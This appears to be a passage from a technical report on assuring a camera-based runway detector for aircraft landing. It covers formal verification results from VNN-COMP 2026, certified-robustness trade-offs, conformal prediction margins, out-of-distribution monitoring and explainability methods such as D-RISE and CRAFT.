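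The library auto_LiRPA automates the interval and linear calculations for large networks. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) points out that it and similar libraries offer a fixed set of methods, and that adding another takes expertise in both formal proof and numerical programming. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on auto_LiRPA, works on many cases at once on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds (the α part) and uses the conditions from each split in the calculation (the β part).

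Splitting the proof into cases, with each undecided ReLU either on or off, can in principle always determine whether the network is robust. But each undecided ReLU may double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce a billion. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs the permitted input changes can switch on or off.

### The 2026 verification competition

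VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Thirteen tools entered in July 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and received no penalties in that track. Two researchers created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

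The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks most relevant to aviation and image recognition.

| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (13,000 weights) | Safe advice over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG16, image classifier (138 million weights) | Same answer when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 18 | 0 | 18 |
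| Reduced YOLOv2, object detector for 52 × 52 images | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Small vision transformers (up to 76,000 weights) | Same answer when any value changes by up to one grey level | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of only +1 and −1 | Same answer for changes of up to 1 to 15 grey levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |

VGG16 was the largest network. Proving all 18 of its problems is an advance in scale, but 18 is a small sample, and a problem that changes only one pixel leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed. The YOLO benchmark is closest to the first landing network. Its property is weaker than a runway detector needs, because the detector could find the runway and still draw a box that cuts off a corner.

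Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. The competition could hardly test this claim because the benchmark's makers had removed most images where attacks had found a counterexample. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. A team should prefer a result that several verifiers reach independently.

### The cost in accuracy

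Networks that are easier to certify are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained with recent certified-robustness methods and checked with α,β-CROWN. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Test images | Permitted change per value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
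|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 grey level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so making a network tolerate changes of eight grey levels reduced accuracy by nearly 40 points. The last column may understate robustness slightly, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 5% of the images across the study's six networks. The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 withstands attacks of the same size on 74% of images, more than double the proportion proven robust. Some of that difference comes from the training methods, and the rest from failures that the attacks missed or proofs that the verifier could not complete.

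More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. Larger networks also help. Hu and colleagues report up to eight points more certified accuracy at a radius of 1 on the large ImageNet dataset than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks achieved.

Losing even one percentage point of accuracy would be too much for a runway detector whose safety analysis allows four failures in 100,000 approaches. The loss may be smaller for runway detection, which has fewer categories than these benchmarks, but a team would have to measure it. Before accepting the robust detector, the team should also train an ordinary one and compare how many runways each misses on clear images.

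### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Their average accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

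The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each network, with up to five minutes per image. When each input value could change by 0.007, the verifier proved 54.3% of images robust on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst networks. Ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars varied less, with standard deviations between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on how much the inputs could change.

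Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers, including LipNeXt, that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points. None gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not show that those improvements were due to chance, because Le and Cao used ordinary training. Papers in this field usually train networks specifically for robustness, which may make the results more consistent.

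The researchers also split the 100 images into halves to see whether a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 97% for digits but fell to 31% for Mars frost at one size of change. With only ten networks, that 31% is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

For an aircraft programme, a robustness result therefore applies to only one set of weights. If the team retrains the detector after correcting a few labels, it must run the verifier again, even if accuracy has not changed. Le and Cao advise against training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs. That seems too strict for a product if the team measures the chosen network again on images it did not use to make the choice, since only one network will fly.

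### Rounding errors in proofs

A verifier usually treats arithmetic as exact, but computers round. The 32-bit format common in neural networks keeps about seven significant digits, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add a layer's terms in different orders and get different results. If the proof shows that the runway score stays ahead by only 0.000001, rounding on the aircraft could reverse the answer.

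According to Le and Cao, Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited this weakness to develop an efficient way to find inputs that break supposedly verified networks, and Manino and colleagues found in a benchmark that 3% of verifiers' verdicts were incorrect.

Lipschitz certificates have a similar problem. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference software for GloRo, a method for training certifiably robust networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance. The power method, a quick way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, is a common cause of such errors. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Teams can guard against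 this by computing an upper bound on each layer's constant after training, with a slower method if necessary.

In 2026, the competition's organisers began requiring counterexamples to obey the input limits exactly. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke those limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise another tool's proof.

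A verifier can allow for rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third, can protect against these errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other verifiers, the team can require every proof to hold by a margin larger than the rounding error it measures between the workstation and the flight computer. Checking the proof with separate software adds further protection.

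### Whether small pixel changes are the right threat

Critics of this research object that a change of half a grey level in every pixel is nothing to worry about during a landing approach. A landing camera has to cope with fog, low sun, a dirty lens and worn paint, which all change the image far more than any radius discussed above, so the objection is strong against using a pixel certificate as evidence about weather. The certificate is still relevant to sensor noise, image compression and EASA's requirement for stability.

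Researchers have responded by describing the physical change directly. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark, the permitted changes come from moving a camera in a three-dimensional model of a room. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of 100 problems and found counterexamples in six. But the movements were only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and an aircraft's camera vibrates much more. The benchmark also gives the verifier only the range of each pixel value, so the proof has to cover many images that no camera movement could produce.

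Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. A generator network produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier analyses the generator and controller as one network with four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding one counterexample. These proofs cover realistic movements of the aircraft, but only for images the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

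For haze, an engineer can use a formula instead of a generator. Thin, even haze moves each pixel value x part of the way towards a pale grey c:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · c

Here t is the density of the haze, from 0 for clear air to 1 for a blank picture. The formula is linear in t, so the engineer can add it to the front of the detector as an extra layer whose only input is t. The verifier then varies one number instead of 150,528, and it can divide the range from 0 to 0.2 into narrow slices to tighten the bounds. At a density of 0.2, haze with a grey level of 200 changes a pixel of 100 by 20 levels, about fifty times the uniform change that the Lipschitz certificate covered.

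Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the far end of the runway fades first. The engineer can allow for this by making t depend on the distance to each point on the ground, which can be calculated from the camera's position and angle. The proof would still apply only to the formula, so the team would have to check the formula against photographs taken in measured visibility, as it would check a simulator.

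## Attaching uncertainty to predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robustness proof bounds how far the runway box can move when the image changes, but the box may be in the wrong place to begin with. The later stages of the landing system need an estimate of how large that error might be, which conformal prediction can provide. They also need a warning when an image is so unlike earlier ones that past errors are no guide, which is the purpose of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Both methods can work with a trained network without changing its weights.

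### How conformal prediction widens a box

Puncc and MAPIE both implement the usual version, split conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled images kept out of training, known as calibration images, and accepts that the left edge of the box will cut into the runway 10% of the time:

1. The program runs the detector on every calibration image and computes a score. Here the score is the position of the predicted left edge minus that of the true one, in pixels, so it is positive when the box cuts off part of the runway.
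2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
3. It picks the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration images, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, it picks the 901st smallest.
4. On each new image, it moves the left edge outwards by that score.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 901st calibration score is at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. A poor detector gets a wide margin, but the guarantee still applies. According to the paper on *Puncc*, it holds for any model, any distribution of data and any number of calibration examples.

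The engineer wants all four edges of the box to clear the runway at once. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 10% failure rate equally, so each edge may fail 2.5% of the time. The program then picks the 976th smallest score for each edge, which is 1,001 × 0.975 = 975.975 rounded up. This is usually more cautious than necessary, because several edges often fail on the same image and the correction counts each failure separately. The engineer could instead score each image by the worst of its four errors and use the 901st smallest score, but then every edge gets the same margin, even one that is rarely wrong.

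The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's width and height. Adding eight pixels on each side would more than triple the width of a distant runway seven pixels wide, but barely change the width of one that fills the picture. For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels instead of a wider box, such as both "runway" and "taxiway" when the image could plausibly show either.

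*TorchCP* (2024), a paper on a competing library, describes Puncc as working poorly with modern deep learning, partly because Puncc ties each score to a particular predictor. Researchers have still used Puncc on runway detectors.

### Conformal prediction on runway images

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied Puncc to two small YOLO detectors. They trained both on 11,546 rendered images from the first version of LARD and kept the real images for the test set. They allowed an error rate of 30%, shared among the four edges of each bounding box.

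They also introduced conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), because ordinary mAP can count a box as correct even if it cuts off part of the runway. C-mAP counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5 and it contains the true box completely. In the table, coverage is the share of predicted boxes that fully contain their runway, and both precision scores are out of 100.

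| Detector | Margin | Coverage (target 70%) | Average margin per edge | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | Not given | 0 pixels | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6 | None | Not given | 0 pixels | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7 | 52.7 |

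Coverage exceeded the target in every case, which the researchers attribute to the Bonferroni correction. The enlarged boxes were on average 11% to 16% longer on each side, a modest increase for a stage that only has to crop the image.

The jump in C-mAP is less impressive than it looks because almost any padding would raise the score. A detector is trained to put each edge of its box exactly on the runway's edge, so each predicted edge will fall outside the runway about as often as inside it. If the four edges erred independently, only about one box in 16 would contain the whole runway. The study didn't compare the conformal margins with a fixed margin chosen by eye. Conformal prediction is useful because it justifies the size of the padding.

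C-mAP also adds little information beyond coverage here, and a certification authority would find coverage easier to interpret. A box that fails to contain its runway counts as both a false alarm and a missed runway, so C-mAP is roughly the square of coverage. The first detector with a fixed margin has a coverage of 0.77, which gives 0.59 when squared, close to the reported C-mAP of 0.57. By the same reasoning, the unpadded boxes probably contained the whole runway in about one image in ten. The differences between the four padded versions may be due to chance, since the conformal experiments reportedly used 20% of the test set, or about 460 images.

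### Whether the guarantee can meet a safety target

A detector that cuts off the runway in up to 30% of images is far less reliable than one that does so in 4 approaches out of 100,000. The engineer can choose a lower error rate, but the guarantee has several limits that matter more as the rate falls.

**The 90% rate is an average over inputs.** Suppose four fifths of the images show the runway from far away, and the box contains the runway in 99% of those. The overall rate is still 90% if the box contains it in only 54% of the close-up images, where the aircraft is about to land. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on microscope images of mouse bone. Several people had labelled each image, so the researchers could check images individually. The simplest of the four conformal methods was right 90% of the time overall, but it reached the 90% level on only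 74% of individual images. The best method reached it on 79%.

An engineer can calibrate each distance segment separately to get a guarantee for each one, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each segment needs enough calibration images, and the guarantee still holds only on average within the segment. According to MAPIE's *v1 release notes*, the current version has no dedicated function for this method, so users have to assemble it themselves. *Puncc* offers a version for classifiers that calibrates each label separately.

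**The 90% figure is also an average over calibration sets.** It is the average coverage engineers would get if they repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh calibration images, but an aircraft flies with the margins from one set. With 1,000 images, the true coverage for that set will usually be between 88% and 92%, so an engineer who must promise at least 90% should aim slightly higher.

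**Small error rates require very large calibration sets.** An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the required score would rank above every score in the set, so only a box covering the whole image is guaranteed. With exactly 999,999, the margin equals the largest error in the set, so one badly labelled image could determine it. Splitting the allowed error rate equally among the box's four edges raises the minimum to 3,999,999. For the runway detector's allowance of 4 in 100,000, the minimum is 24,999 approaches, or 99,999 with four edges. To be 95% confident that the margins from a particular calibration set meet the target, the team needs about three times as many.

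**Video frames are not independent examples.** At 30 frames a second, a million frames cover only about 400 approaches. Frames from one approach share the same runway, light and dirt on the lens, so they are not exchangeable with a frame from a different airport. The team can avoid this problem by giving each approach a single score, the largest error on any of its frames. The guarantee then covers the whole approach, which is also what the safety analysis requires, but the team needs 1,000 approaches to get 1,000 calibration examples.

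In the C-mAP study, coverage included only predicted boxes that the program had paired with a runway, so missed runways didn't count. If the detector draws no box, there is nothing to widen. An extension called conformal risk control can limit other errors, such as the average share of objects missed. MAPIE offers it for classification and for labelling individual pixels. Zouzou and colleagues cite earlier work by Andéol and colleagues that used it to detect railway signals.

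These limits make conformal prediction more convincing for moderate error rates. A 95% margin on the box is useful for deciding how much of the image to crop or when to distrust a frame. For error rates of a few in 100,000, conformal prediction needs about as much data as counting failures, so it doesn't shrink the test campaign.

### Calibration data that no longer match

Exchangeability fails if an airline starts flying to snowy airports and the calibration set has few images of them. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration example by how well it represents present conditions. If 2% of the calibration images show snow but 20% of flights will, each snowy image gets a weight of about 10 and each of the others about 0.8. The program then moves up the sorted scores until it has covered 90% of the total weight. The weights have to be accurate, and no weighting helps if the calibration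 set has no snow at all.

The 2023 paper on *Puncc* lists a weighted method and EnbPI for numerical predictions, and notes that both need extra assumptions. The *Puncc* repository no longer lists the weighted method separately. EnbPI is for time series such as electricity demand, where the true value arrives soon after each prediction, so the method can keep replacing old errors with recent ones. For a landing camera, the true values aren't available during the approach, although an airline could compute the errors afterwards from recorded positions.

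MAPIE instead provides tests of whether new data are still exchangeable with the old. An airline could run these on recorded flights and recalibrate when a test fails. Zouzou and colleagues mention a method by Massena and colleagues (2025) that uses Lipschitz-bounded networks to keep the guarantee valid when someone deliberately tampers with images.

### Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

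A conformal margin does not distinguish between two causes of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself. For example, nobody could place the edges of a seven-pixel runway exactly. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the network has seen too few similar images, and it is the only kind that more training data can reduce.

Two libraries collect most of the methods for estimating these quantities. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) is a PyTorch library with tools for training and evaluation. Probly also works with scikit-learn and Flax.

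The simplest method, a deep ensemble, trains the same network several times from different random starting points and compares the answers. For a classifier, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + average of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

Here pₘ holds the label probabilities from network m, and p̄ is the average across networks. H is entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and KL measures how far one network's probabilities are from the average. If ten networks all give "runway" a probability of 50%, all the uncertainty is in the first term. If five give it 99% and five give it 1%, the average is still 50%, but over 90% of the uncertainty is in the second term, which measures disagreement. For a runway box, the engineer could measure disagreement by the spread of the predicted edges.

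An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computing of one, so researchers have looked for approximations. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network but runs it many times on each image, switching off a different random part each time. A Bayesian neural network learns a range for each weight and draws a new set of weights for every run. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) needs only one run and measures how far the network's internal description of the image is from those of the training images. Evidential methods also need only one run, because they train the network to output the strength of the evidence for its prediction.

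Hofman and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, using ResNet50, a standard classifier. The third column gives the network's average accuracy as it skips more and more of the images it is least certain about. The last two columns give the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Similar" images show objects that resemble the training classes, and "different" ones show plants, animals or surface textures.

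| Method | Runs per image | Accuracy when allowed to abstain | Similar unfamiliar images | Different unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian neural network | 100 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| DDU | 1 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential classifier | 1 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |

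Running the network 100 times with dropout produced no real improvement over running the ordinary network once. A camera at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so each of 100 sequential runs would have to finish in about a third of a millisecond. Because dropout makes random choices, it can also give different answers for the same image, which makes tests harder to repeat unless the team fixes those choices in advance.

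Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles as the most consistent option and DDU where computing power is limited. The DDU recommendation needs care, because DDU did much worse than the ordinary network on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it did better than the ordinary network on both similar and dissimilar unfamiliar images, so its ranking depends heavily on the data.

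Lafage and colleagues also found that deep ensembles performed best overall. Using three large image classifiers instead of one raised the share of ImageNet images the system could classify from 64.2% to 67.6% while keeping errors to 5%. On road scenes, where the task was to label every pixel, four networks were more accurate than one, but their predicted probabilities were about three times further from the true success rates. The researchers attribute this larger gap to the altered images they used in training. Packed-Ensembles, a compact version with a quarter of the ensemble's weights, kept only a small part of the gain in accuracy.

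Neither benchmark includes a network that draws boxes, so the results are only indirect evidence about runway detectors. In the C-mAP study, the two detectors were trained on the same images, but the accuracy of their boxes showed no clear correlation when both were run on the same images. Comparing two different designs might therefore reveal errors that either would make alone.

Ensembles also come with no guarantee, but an engineer can add one. Puncc's locally adaptive method divides each calibration error by an estimate of how uncertain the network was on that image. If the estimate is the spread σ(x) of an ensemble, the interval for one edge becomes

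predicted position ± q · σ(x)

where q is the conformal quantile of the divided errors. The ensemble determines which images get wide margins, and the calibration set determines how wide they are. The guarantee is still an average, but the box no longer gets the same margin in easy and hard images.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

OOD detection turns an image into a single number that should be high for unfamiliar inputs. Oodeel implements 15 methods that work on already trained classifiers. The oldest uses the network's highest label probability:

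u(x) = 1 − max pᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The z values are the network's raw scores for the labels, and u is high when no label stands out. This rule's weakness is that the probabilities depend only on differences between raw scores. Scores of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 1 and −4.

The energy method keeps the information that this loses:

u(x) = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

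The first pair now gives −10.0 and the second −1.0, so the second image counts as less familiar. This depends on networks producing weaker raw scores for unfamiliar inputs, which is common but not guaranteed.

Other methods use the network's internal features. The nearest-neighbour method stores these features for the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the closest stored ones. This would suit the runway detector better, because it doesn't need a score for every label. But *Oodeel* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2023) still lists object detection as a future extension, so the team would have to write and check the code for it themselves.

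### Setting the threshold

Oodeel leaves the user to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. DEEL's documentation page *OOD methods* describes a shortcut that should return 0 for familiar images and 1 for unfamiliar ones, but the code below it returns the raw scores. A monitor built from the description could malfunction without an error message, which is a good reason to test a library's functions on simple cases first.

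The engineer can set the threshold the same way as a conformal margin. With 1,000 calibration images from inside the ODD and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. *Puncc* automates this for anomaly detection. This threshold limits false alarms on familiar images, but it cannot limit missed alarms, because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar images.

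Benchmarks estimate the rate of missed alarms by testing on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. OpenOOD, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, specifies which datasets and scores to use so that results are comparable. Both uncertainty libraries use its test images or procedure. Its harder sets for ImageNet include SSB-hard, with 49,000 images of classes easily confused with the training classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure no training class appeared.

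On these harder sets, the best result from Hofman and colleagues was 0.806, compared with 0.777 for an ordinary network. It came from a method that treats an ensemble's answers as a set of plausible probabilities. Lafage and colleagues used a large vision transformer and got 0.780 with one network and 0.788 with an ensemble of three. On very different images, the single transformer reached 0.908, well above every ResNet50 result in probly. The two studies differ in their scoring rules and possibly in their exact image sets, but the comparison suggests that a better base network can help more than a better uncertainty method.

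These averages make the alarms look better than they would be in practice. When Lafage and colleagues set the threshold to limit one kind of error to 5%, the other kind still affected 62% of the harder images, even with the ensemble. A monitor with that threshold would either miss most similar unfamiliar scenes or flag most familiar ones.

Suppose the landing system meets unfamiliar conditions in one approach in 1,000, the detector fails each time, and the monitor misses 40% of these cases. The system then gives wrong guidance without a warning in 4 approaches out of 10,000, ten times the allowance for the first network. The monitor reduces the risk, but the designers also have to keep unfamiliar conditions rare by choosing the ODD and the training images well.

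### False alarms over a whole approach

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per frame would raise about 120 false alarms per landing, and pilots would soon ignore it or switch it off. The approach in LARD 2 takes about 82 seconds at 70 metres per second, a typical approach speed for an airliner, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 2,460 images in that time.

Combining frames can make warnings much more reliable. The system might warn the pilot only when at least 15 of the last 30 frames exceed the threshold. If false alarms occurred independently in 5% of frames, the chance of a false warning anywhere in the approach would be less than one in 100 million. If a smeared lens pushed 70% of frames over the threshold, the warning would still have an over 99% chance of appearing within any given second. Combining frames delays the warning by up to a second, or 70 metres of flight.

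In practice, false alarms are correlated from frame to frame, because an unusual roof or a reflection from a lake stays in view for many frames and keeps the score high. In the worst case, all the false alarms fall in 5% of approaches and affect every frame of them, so voting among frames removes none. One approach in 20 would then trigger a false warning, which is far too many if the response is to abandon the approach.

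The true figure is somewhere between these extremes, and the team can find it only by testing on complete approaches. LARD 2's published images are separate random viewpoints, so the team would have to render or record sequences. It can then treat each approach as one calibration example and score it by the highest number of flagged frames in any one-second window. With 1,000 familiar approaches and a permitted false-warning rate of 1%, the system should warn only when the count exceeds the 991st smallest score. This calculation makes no assumption about how frames within an approach are related, but the approaches have to be exchangeable.

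### Unfamiliar images and the limits of the ODD

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can disagree with whether the aircraft is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The "In ODD" label that Bougacha and colleagues use depends only on the aircraft's position and orientation, so no OOD score should be expected to distinguish between approaches 2.9° and 3.1° from the centreline, although only the second is past the limit.

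| | Looks familiar to the network | Looks unfamiliar to the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | An ordinary daylight approach | A runway in red desert, if the training images had none |
| **Outside the ODD** | An approach slightly too far to one side | Thick fog |

Detecting an approach slightly too far to one side requires a range check on position, using satellite navigation or another sensor independent of the camera. An OOD alarm over the red desert may be unnecessary if the detector works on the new scenery, but it also shows developers what their training set lacks. Both checks should catch the fog if the aircraft has a visibility report or a sensor to compare with the ODD.

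The detector can also be wrong on a familiar image inside the ODD, for example when it draws its box around a taxiway that resembles many training runways. An OOD score may stay low for such an image. The plausibility checks in Xwing's health monitor are better suited to catching this error because they examine the output instead of the image. A run-time monitor for landing therefore needs range checks, an OOD score and output checks. The team should test all three on the same approaches and count the errors that none of them catches, since a scene that causes one check to fail may cause the others to fail too.

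## Explaining a model's decisions and tracing them to training data

A run-time monitor can flag a bad frame without showing the engineer what caused the error. For example, the runway detector might keep drawing its box around a taxiway at one airport. Attribution and concept methods help the developer find which part of the image the network is responding to, and influence functions help find the training images that made it respond that way.

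### Who needs an explanation

A developer looking for a fault has the network, the data and plenty of time, and can test any idea an explanation suggests. An assessor judging the design wants to know whether the detector relies on runway features throughout the ODD. A pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to follow the guidance.

Xplique and Captum are mainly for developers. The 2022 paper on Xplique describes three modules. The attribution module contains more than 14 methods for images, tables and time series. The feature visualisation module creates an artificial image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The concept module measures how much the network's answer depends on something a person can name, such as threshold stripes. The library has since grown to include methods from more than 50 papers, according to Thomas Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*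 (2025).

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) sorts Captum's methods by what they measure. Primary attribution estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output. Layer attribution estimates how much each neuron in a chosen layer contributes to the output, and neuron attribution estimates how much each pixel contributes to one hidden neuron. A developer could use layer attribution to find a neuron that contributes to the false box, then use neuron attribution to see which pixels activate that neuron.

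These libraries are less useful to an assessor. Xplique can score attribution maps, and its concept methods summarise many images at once, but someone still has to argue that the chosen images represent the ODD. Although EASA's explainability objectives also cover pilots, neither library is designed for use during an approach. Some methods run the detector thousands of times per image. At 10 milliseconds per run, 5,000 runs take 50 seconds, more than half of the 82-second approach. Gradient maps are much faster, but a pilot would have to interpret a blurry heatmap while landing, so a warning or a margin of error would be more useful.

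### Maps from gradients

SmoothGrad is a simple gradient-based method, available in both libraries:

1. The developer chooses one number to explain, such as the detector's confidence in the false box.
2. The program makes about 50 copies of the image and adds different random noise to each.
3. For each copy, it computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixel values.
4. It averages the gradients and displays their size as brightness.

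In symbols, with s for the confidence and x for the image:

map(x) = | average of ∇s(x + noise) |

Without the noise, this is the older method called Saliency, whose maps tend to be speckled.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, not importance. If the detector is already 99.9% confident, making the threshold stripes slightly paler may have no effect. The stripes then look unimportant on the map, even if the detector would miss the runway without them. Grad-CAM, another popular method, uses gradients to weight the patterns found by one of the network's last layers. It highlights a few broad patches instead of individual pixels.

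### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Another way to find out what matters is to cover parts of the picture and see whether the box survives. Most methods of this kind explain a classifier's label. As *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out, an explanation of a detector must also account for where the box is. D-RISE, which *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced, does this as follows:

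1. The program records the position and label of the box to be explained.
2. It generates several thousand random masks, each hiding different parts of the image.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image.
4. It compares the resulting boxes with the original and gives the mask a weight w, which is high if a similar box is still there.
5. It adds up the masks, each multiplied by its weight:

map = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …

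Each mask M is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden. If the detector still produces the false box mainly when a certain taxiway sign is visible, the sign's pixels get a high total. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so a manufacturer can use it on a supplier's detector.

LIME works similarly but hides whole patches of similar colour and fits a linear formula to the results. *Det-LIME* (2026) adapts it to detectors that count seals and seabirds in drone images, producing a separate map for each animal. Regions outside an animal's box sometimes influenced its detection. For a runway detector, a map confined to the box would hide any reliance on nearby buildings. Bougacha and colleagues cite BE-LIME, by Xi Chen and colleagues (2025), as work on explaining runway detectors trained on LARD.

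### Extracting concepts with CRAFT

An attribution map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network responded to there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a standard classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT identified two concepts behind the answer, "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often contain dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow, and the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

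CRAFT finds such concepts without anyone listing them beforehand:

1. The program collects images to which the network gives the same label and cuts them into small crops.
2. It runs each crop through the first part of the network and records the activations, the numbers which that part passes on.
3. It looks for a short list of patterns that can approximately rebuild every crop's activations by addition. Each pattern is a concept.
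4. It varies the amount of each concept, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the answer changes.
5. It shows the developer the crops that contain most of each concept, and marks where the concept occurs in a new image.

For example, suppose the program finds the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (4, 2, 0) contains two units of the first pattern and none of the second, while a crop with (2, 2, 3) contains one unit of each. Real networks have hundreds of activations per crop, and the fit is approximate. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can split it by repeating the process in an earlier layer.

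A person has to name the concepts. If the crops for one concept all show white stripes on tarmac, the developer might call it "threshold stripes", but the network may be responding to any high-contrast stripes, including those of a pedestrian crossing. ANITI lists automatic concept extraction among the features added to Xplique in 2024. Fel's separate CRAFT package supports PyTorch as well as TensorFlow.

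### Scoring a map

Two methods often produce different maps for the same image, so developers need a way to tell which map better reflects what the network computed. The most common score comes from the deletion test, which removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, usually by painting them grey, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. The invented figures below compare a map with a random ranking.

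| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, highest-ranked pixels first | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The score is the area under the curve. For the map, with steps of a quarter, it is

0.25 × (0.95/2 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.375

For the random order it is about 0.61. A lower area is better, so this map has found pixels that matter.

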